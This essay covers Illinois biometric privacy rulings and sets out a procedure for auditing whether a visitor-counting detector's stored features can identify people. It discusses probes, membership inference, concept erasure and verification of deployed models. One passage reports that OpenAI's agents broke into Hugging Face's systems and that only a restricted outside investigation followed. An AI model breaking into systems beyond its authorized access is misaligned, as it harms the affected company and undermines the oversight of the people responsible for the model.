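The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, has so far decided cases on other grounds. Samsung's phones group photographs by person, using face templates stored on the phone. In August 2026, the court ruled for Samsung in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (FindLaw) because the users had not plausibly alleged that the company controlled those templates. The court compared Samsung to the maker of an optical drawing aid, who does not possess the portraits customers draw with it. In a footnote,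 the judges assumed without deciding that the templates were biometric data.

A month earlier, the same court had revived a suit over a tool for trying on glasses. The company did not dispute that facial geometry is a biometric identifier, so Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption* concerns the Act's health care exception.

Control was also the issue in a suit over a Hyundai camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road. A judge dismissed the suit in 2025 because the driver had not alleged that Hyundai could access the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hyundai Defeats Privacy Suit Over Driver Alertness System Data* (2025). Bott's *7th Circ. May Seek Ill. Justices' Input In Hyundai BIPA Row* (2026) reports that one judge at the appeal hearing in February 2026 suggested that the Illinois Supreme Court might need to answer the question.

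The Samsung ruling would probably protect the manufacturer of a visitor-counting camera that keeps everything on the device. It would give less protection to the shop, which runs the camera and controls whatever it stores.

Illinois legislators have not settled what "identifier" means either. They amended the Act in August 2024 to allow electronic consent and to limit each person to one payment instead of one for every scan, but the definition of a biometric identifier still doesn't mention an ability to identify. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied the payment limit to cases already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

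### The missing evidence

To test Meta's claim, the court would have needed to know whether signatures from two photographs of the same stranger were more alike than signatures from different people, and how often a match would be wrong. Nelson mentions no such measurement from either side. The gender error he cites does not settle the question, because a system can get a man's gender wrong and still match two pictures of him.

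McCoy's declaration addressed what Facebook kept. A court could have checked it against the company's storage records and asked whether Facebook held other named photographs of people without accounts. With those answers, it could have distinguished two claims that the ruling conflates: that a signature contains too little information to recognize Zellmer, and that Meta had nothing to compare it with.

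## How an audit could test a claim that a system only detects

The court in Zellmer's case had no measurement of how well Facebook's signatures could tell strangers apart. An auditor could measure this for face signatures or for the features a visitor counter computes. But the claim "this system does not recognize people" is too vague to test. A supplier might mean that the system runs no matching software, which an auditor could check in the source code, or that nobody could recognize people from what the system computes, which an auditor would need experiments to check. Nobody appears to have published a full audit of this kind for a person detector, although existing research covers most of the steps.

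### Four statements that can fail

An auditor can replace the claim with statements that an experiment could prove false:

| Statement | Test | The statement fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs do not vary with identity | Film people standing on the same marks, and train a probe to name them from the boxes and confidence scores | The probe can tell apart people of similar height |
| Stored features do not match people beyond a stated rate | Compare features of the same people from different days | The share of correct matches exceeds the rate |
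| A little fine-tuning does not produce a recognizer | Retrain the detector with a fixed number of labelled pictures | It recognizes new people better than a free image model retrained the same way |
| Nobody can detect who was in the training data | Run membership inference on training pictures and on comparable pictures left out | The attack finds more training pictures than a stated rate, with few false flags |

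The output test compares only people of similar height because taller people have taller bounding boxes. Without that restriction, almost every detector would fail the test for a reason that has little to do with recognition.

For stored features, the supplier has to state the match rate along with the time between visits, the match threshold and the number of labelled pictures available to the attacker, because each of these conditions can change the rate. Once they are fixed, an audit could disprove a claim such as "the features match fewer than 0.1% of people a week later", whereas "the features are anonymous" is too vague to test.

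The fine-tuning test should compare the detector with a model anyone can download, because an attacker can retrain almost any image network to recognize people. If the detector is no better a starting point, releasing it adds little risk. The auditor should also try fine-tuning without pictures of people, which improved CLIP's matching of people in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

For the membership test, the developer should set aside a random sample of pictures before training. Otherwise the attack may detect some other difference between the pictures used in training and those that weren't. Testing whether the model reveals that a person, and not just a particular photograph, was in the training data also requires new pictures of people who appear in that data.

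### What the auditor needs to see

Auditors, like attackers, can have black-box or white-box access to a model. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), white-box access includes the weights and the training data. Grey-box access covers the deployed system's logs and settings, but not the weights or training data.

An auditor with black-box access to a visitor counter can test its outputs, and one with grey-box access could also test any feature vectors the system stores. Fine-tuning requires the weights, and a thorough membership test requires the training data. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have only black-box access, and companies are becoming more restrictive as competition grows. Auditors can download the weights of an open detector such as YOLO26, but not those of a camera maker's private model.

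More data can sometimes make up for less access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors. They varied how many of a model's layers each auditor could read, how many queries it could make and how large its own network was. Extra queries and a larger network helped more than access when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups. Access to the internals was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input.

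Neither task involved identity. The feature test requires access to the model's internals, so an auditor who receives only boxes cannot measure the features directly, however many pictures they submit. Tests of outputs can also miss problems that tests of internals reveal. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes an audit that changed models' internal features and often found substantial bias where input-output tests had found little.

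Even after a serious incident, an outside investigator may get little access. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. The researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

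### The procedure

With white-box access, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the model.** The supplier commits to one set of weights before it sees any of the audit pictures.
2. **Film new people.** The auditor films people who are not in the training data, on different days and in different clothes.
3. **Choose the layers.** The auditor tests every layer whose features the system stores or sends, any vectors the tracker keeps, and several other layers from early to late.
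4. **Set a floor and a ceiling.** The auditor runs the same tests on an untrained copy of the network and on a model built for recognition.
5. **Strengthen the attack in stages.** The auditor starts with distances between features, then trains a linear probe, a small nonlinear network and a full re-ID branch.
6. **Invert the features.** The auditor trains a decoder to reconstruct the pictures and runs a face recognizer on the results.
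7. **Test the weights.** The auditor fine-tunes the detector and runs the membership attacks.
8. **Break down the results.** The auditor reports each result separately by age, gender, skin tone and other relevant groups.

A supplier that must commit to a model before seeing the audit data cannot tailor the model to the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest supplier who knows the audit data can prepare a model that passes and then behaves differently in use. One such model scored over 99% on the audit data but less than 30% on new data of the same kind. A public re-identification benchmark is therefore a poor choice for an audit, because the supplier can see the data in advance.

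Guidance on testing biometric devices has long required unseen data. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) distinguishes tests of algorithms on a fixed database, tests of complete systems in a simulated setting, and tests in actual use. Filming volunteers in a mock shop is the second kind of test. It suits this audit because the auditor knows who is in each picture, which is hard to establish in a real shop.

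The auditor should report same-day and different-day results separately, because an average of the two would hide how much a system relies on clothing.

Testing only one layer could also mislead, because a simple probe may extract identity more easily from a later layer than from an earlier one. The audit needs the untrained copy because even random features can support a linear probe, as Kutluozen and colleagues showed.

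An audit should also test safeguards with the same series of attacks. One safeguard, confusion loss, almost eliminated matching by whole-body pictures, but Nguyen and colleagues partly restored it by cropping the pictures.

### An invented audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A supplier sells a visitor counter that deletes its video but stores one feature vector per person. The supplier states that anyone who obtained the vectors could match fewer than 0.1% of visitors on a later day.

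The auditor films 5,000 people twice, a week apart, in different clothes, and uses the footage of 1,000 of them to train the attacks. Each attack learns to transform the vectors so that two vectors of the same person become more similar. It cannot learn the names of the people in the final test because none of them were used in training.

The auditor uses a second group of 1,000 people to set the match threshold. Comparing each person's first visit with everyone else's second visit gives 999,000 comparisons between different people. The auditor chooses a threshold that about ten of these, or one in 100,000, exceed.

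The audit tests the attack on the other 3,000 people, with one trial per person. The attack succeeds if the similarity between that person's two vectors exceeds the threshold.

| Attack | Matches, untrained copy | Matches, detector | Match rate, detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between vectors | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 0% |
| Linear transformation | 2 of 3,000 | 15 of 3,000 | 0.5% |
| Small nonlinear network | 12 of 3,000 | 90 of 3,000 | 3% |

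For the ceiling, the auditor runs a dedicated re-ID model on the original video, and it matches 1,800 of the 3,000 people, or 60%.

Finding no matches by distance does not prove that the true rate is zero. If the rate is p, the probability of no matches in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

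Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. With 3,000 trials, it gives an upper limit of 0.1%. Iyer (2015), a statistician at NIST, explains that it works well with about 30 or more trials. With ten trials, the rule gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

The trials have to be independent. Filming 300 people ten times each would also produce 3,000 attempts, but if the system failed to match someone once, it would probably fail again. Iyer warns that a related rule for choosing sample sizes has no mathematical justification when testers reuse the same people. It is safer to count each person once. If the system matches none of the 300 in any attempt, the limit is 3/300, or 1% of people.

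About 10,000 people may pass a station camera each day. If all of them had passed it before, a true rate at the 0.1% limit would mean ten correct matches a day, or 3,650 a year. The audit could not rule this out, even though the distance attack found nobody.

The nonlinear attack matters more because its 3% rate would mean about 300 correct matches a day, so the supplier's statement fails. A narrower statement, that direct comparison of the vectors matches at most 0.1% of visitors, would pass. The untrained copy gave only 12 matches, which suggests that most of the 90 depend on what the detector learned.

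Those 300 correct matches would be hard to separate from the false ones. Comparing 10,000 visitors with 10,000 stored vectors takes 100 million comparisons, which would produce about 1,000 false matches at a rate of one per 100,000. Fewer than a quarter of all the matches would be correct.

An employer with eight night-shift workers has a much easier task. Comparing eight new vectors with eight stored ones involves only 56 comparisons between different people. The employer could set a lower threshold that allows one false match in 100 such comparisons and still expect fewer than one error. The lower threshold would also find more of the correct matches, so 3% understates what this employer could learn.

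The average may also hide differences between groups. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 people are over 65 and account for 60 of the 90 matches. Their match rate is 10%, while everyone else's is 1.25%. Finding no matches is also weaker evidence in a smaller group. If the attack had matched none of the 600 older people, the rule of three would only give an upper limit of 0.5% on their match rate.

The results may not carry over to a particular station or shop, where the light, crowds and camera angles are different. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield note in *Fundamental Issues in Biometric Performance Testing* that the performance of biometric systems in the field often differs from their performance in the laboratory by orders of magnitude. The audit's 3% applies only to the conditions it tested, so a supplier should not quote it as a guarantee.

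### Erasing identity from the features

After failing this audit, the supplier might try to remove identity from the vectors before storing them. *LEACE* (2023) describes a fast method for this kind of editing, called least-squares concept erasure. It doesn't retrain the network. Given feature vectors x with labels Z for the attribute to remove, it computes

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector. The matrix W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P selects the directions in which the rescaled features correlate with the labels. LEACE subtracts the part of each vector that lies in those directions.

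After the edit, every group has the same average vector. The LEACE paper proves that this is exactly the condition under which no linear probe can do better than giving the same answer for every picture, as measured by log loss or any other convex loss. LEACE also makes the smallest edit, in average squared distance, that meets this condition. In a test on short biographies, it removed linearly readable information about gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

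The guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes. Suppose that after erasure one feature is −2 or 2 in Anna's pictures and −1 or 1 in Ben's, with each value equally common. Both averages are zero, so the condition holds. But squaring the feature gives 4 for Anna and 1 for Ben, which always tells them apart. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives a similar example in two dimensions, where a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE.

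The gap is large in practice. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to the features that four general image encoders computed from celebrity photographs. They erased attributes of the pictures, not identities, and measured how well attackers could recover them by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Attacker after LEACE | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, on the data used to fit the eraser | 0.500 |
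| Linear probe, on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small nonlinear network, on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The mathematics guarantees the 0.500. A supplier who reports that score as evidence of privacy has only confirmed that the software works as designed.

He and colleagues also found that a comparison with a simple baseline can hide a leak. They tried to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which often accompanies a collapsed lung, from features of chest X-rays. The collapsed-lung diagnosis alone predicted the tube with an AUC of 0.886. An attack on the erased features scored 0.804, so the features appeared to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attack still scored 0.771. Similarly, a probe on a detector's outputs might identify people less accurately than height alone would, yet still distinguish people of the same height.

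Identity is harder to erase than a yes-or-no attribute. In one of the LEACE experiments, removing a label with 18 categories took 17 dimensions. Removing the identities of 500 people could take 499, leaving only 13 dimensions of a 512-dimensional vector. LEACE's guarantee would still cover only those 500 people, and a shop cannot supply labelled pictures of future visitors. Removing the directions along which known people differ most may help with strangers, but when George and colleagues tried this on CLIP, it kept most of its ability to match new people.

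Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) propose a stronger eraser in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, which tries to make the whole distribution of features, not only the average, the same for every group. They still call nonlinear erasure "largely an open problem". *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees, and derives a guarantee for features that are independent of the erased attribute. An auditor would still have to test whether training has achieved that independence for a particular detector, using nonlinear attacks on data from new people.

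### Matching the audited model to the deployed one

A good audit result is useless if the camera runs a different model from the one audited. The simplest check uses a hash, a short code computed from a model's weights, which changes if any weight changes. An auditor who can open the camera can compute its model's hash and compare it with the audited model's. If the operator reports the hash instead, they could give the audited model's hash while running another model.

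Cryptography can remove the need for this trust. Luck and colleagues describe a process in which the supplier publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one model without revealing the weights. For each later output, the supplier provides a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced the output but reveals nothing else about the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies the idea to a bank that has to prove its credit scores come from an approved model. The proofs can be slow, and according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the time and memory they need depend heavily on the model's design. Producing a proof for every frame of a video would probably be impractical, but an auditor could demand proofs for frames chosen at random.

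An audit can also run on secure hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes running it inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a record linking the hashes of the model, the audit software and the test data to the result. When the model later runs in an enclave, each output comes with a signed record showing that the audited model produced it. If the supplier loads a different model, the hashes don't match and the enclave stops.

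Schnabl and colleagues tested this on a language model with eight billion weights. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without the enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. A detector such as YOLOv5m, with about 21 million weights, would be much easier to run, though many cheap cameras may lack suitable hardware. Users also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

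Both methods can confirm which model produced a box, but neither shows by itself what else the camera does. An operator could run the audited detector, copy its features and send them to a separate matching program. To rule this out, the signed record would have to cover all the software that handles the video and features, and the auditor would have to check that no copy of the video leaves by another route.

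### What a passed audit leaves open

An audit can prove that identity can be extracted from a system, but not that extraction is impossible. "LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" notes that, in the worst case, features could contain encrypted information that no practical probe could read without the key. An ordinary detector is unlikely to encrypt identities by accident. It is more likely that an attacker will later have a better method or more labelled pictures than the auditor had. An audit report should therefore state which attacks failed and how much data and computing they used.

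An update can also make an audit's results obsolete. New weights require new tests, and changed settings may too, even if the weights stay the same. In the Ultralytics tracker, for example, one line in a settings file turns on appearance matching. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI companies, proposes continuous assurance instead of a single inspection. For a visitor counter, the auditor could rerun the tests after each update, but would need new pictures if the supplier had learned too much about the old ones.

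The strongest objection to auditing features is that many operators also keep the video. In the invented audit, the best attack on the stored vectors matched 3% of people, while a re-ID model matched 60% from the video. If the shop kept its recordings, removing all identity information from the vectors would not lower the 60%. Azizian and Bajić warn that someone who stole data from traffic cameras could track people and learn their routines. A thief with ordinary video could do the same without the detector.

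An auditor should therefore begin by finding out what the system stores, who can read it and when the operator deletes it. Where nonlinear attackers are a concern, He and colleagues likewise recommend access restrictions and data use agreements. If a counter deletes the video and features as soon as it updates the total, someone who later steals its storage gets no pictures or vectors to match, whatever the detector computed. Someone who controls the running camera could still copy the video and features before they are deleted, so the auditor also has to check who can log in or change the camera's software. These checks are much cheaper than filming 5,000 people, and for a shop that only needs a count, they may prevent more harm.
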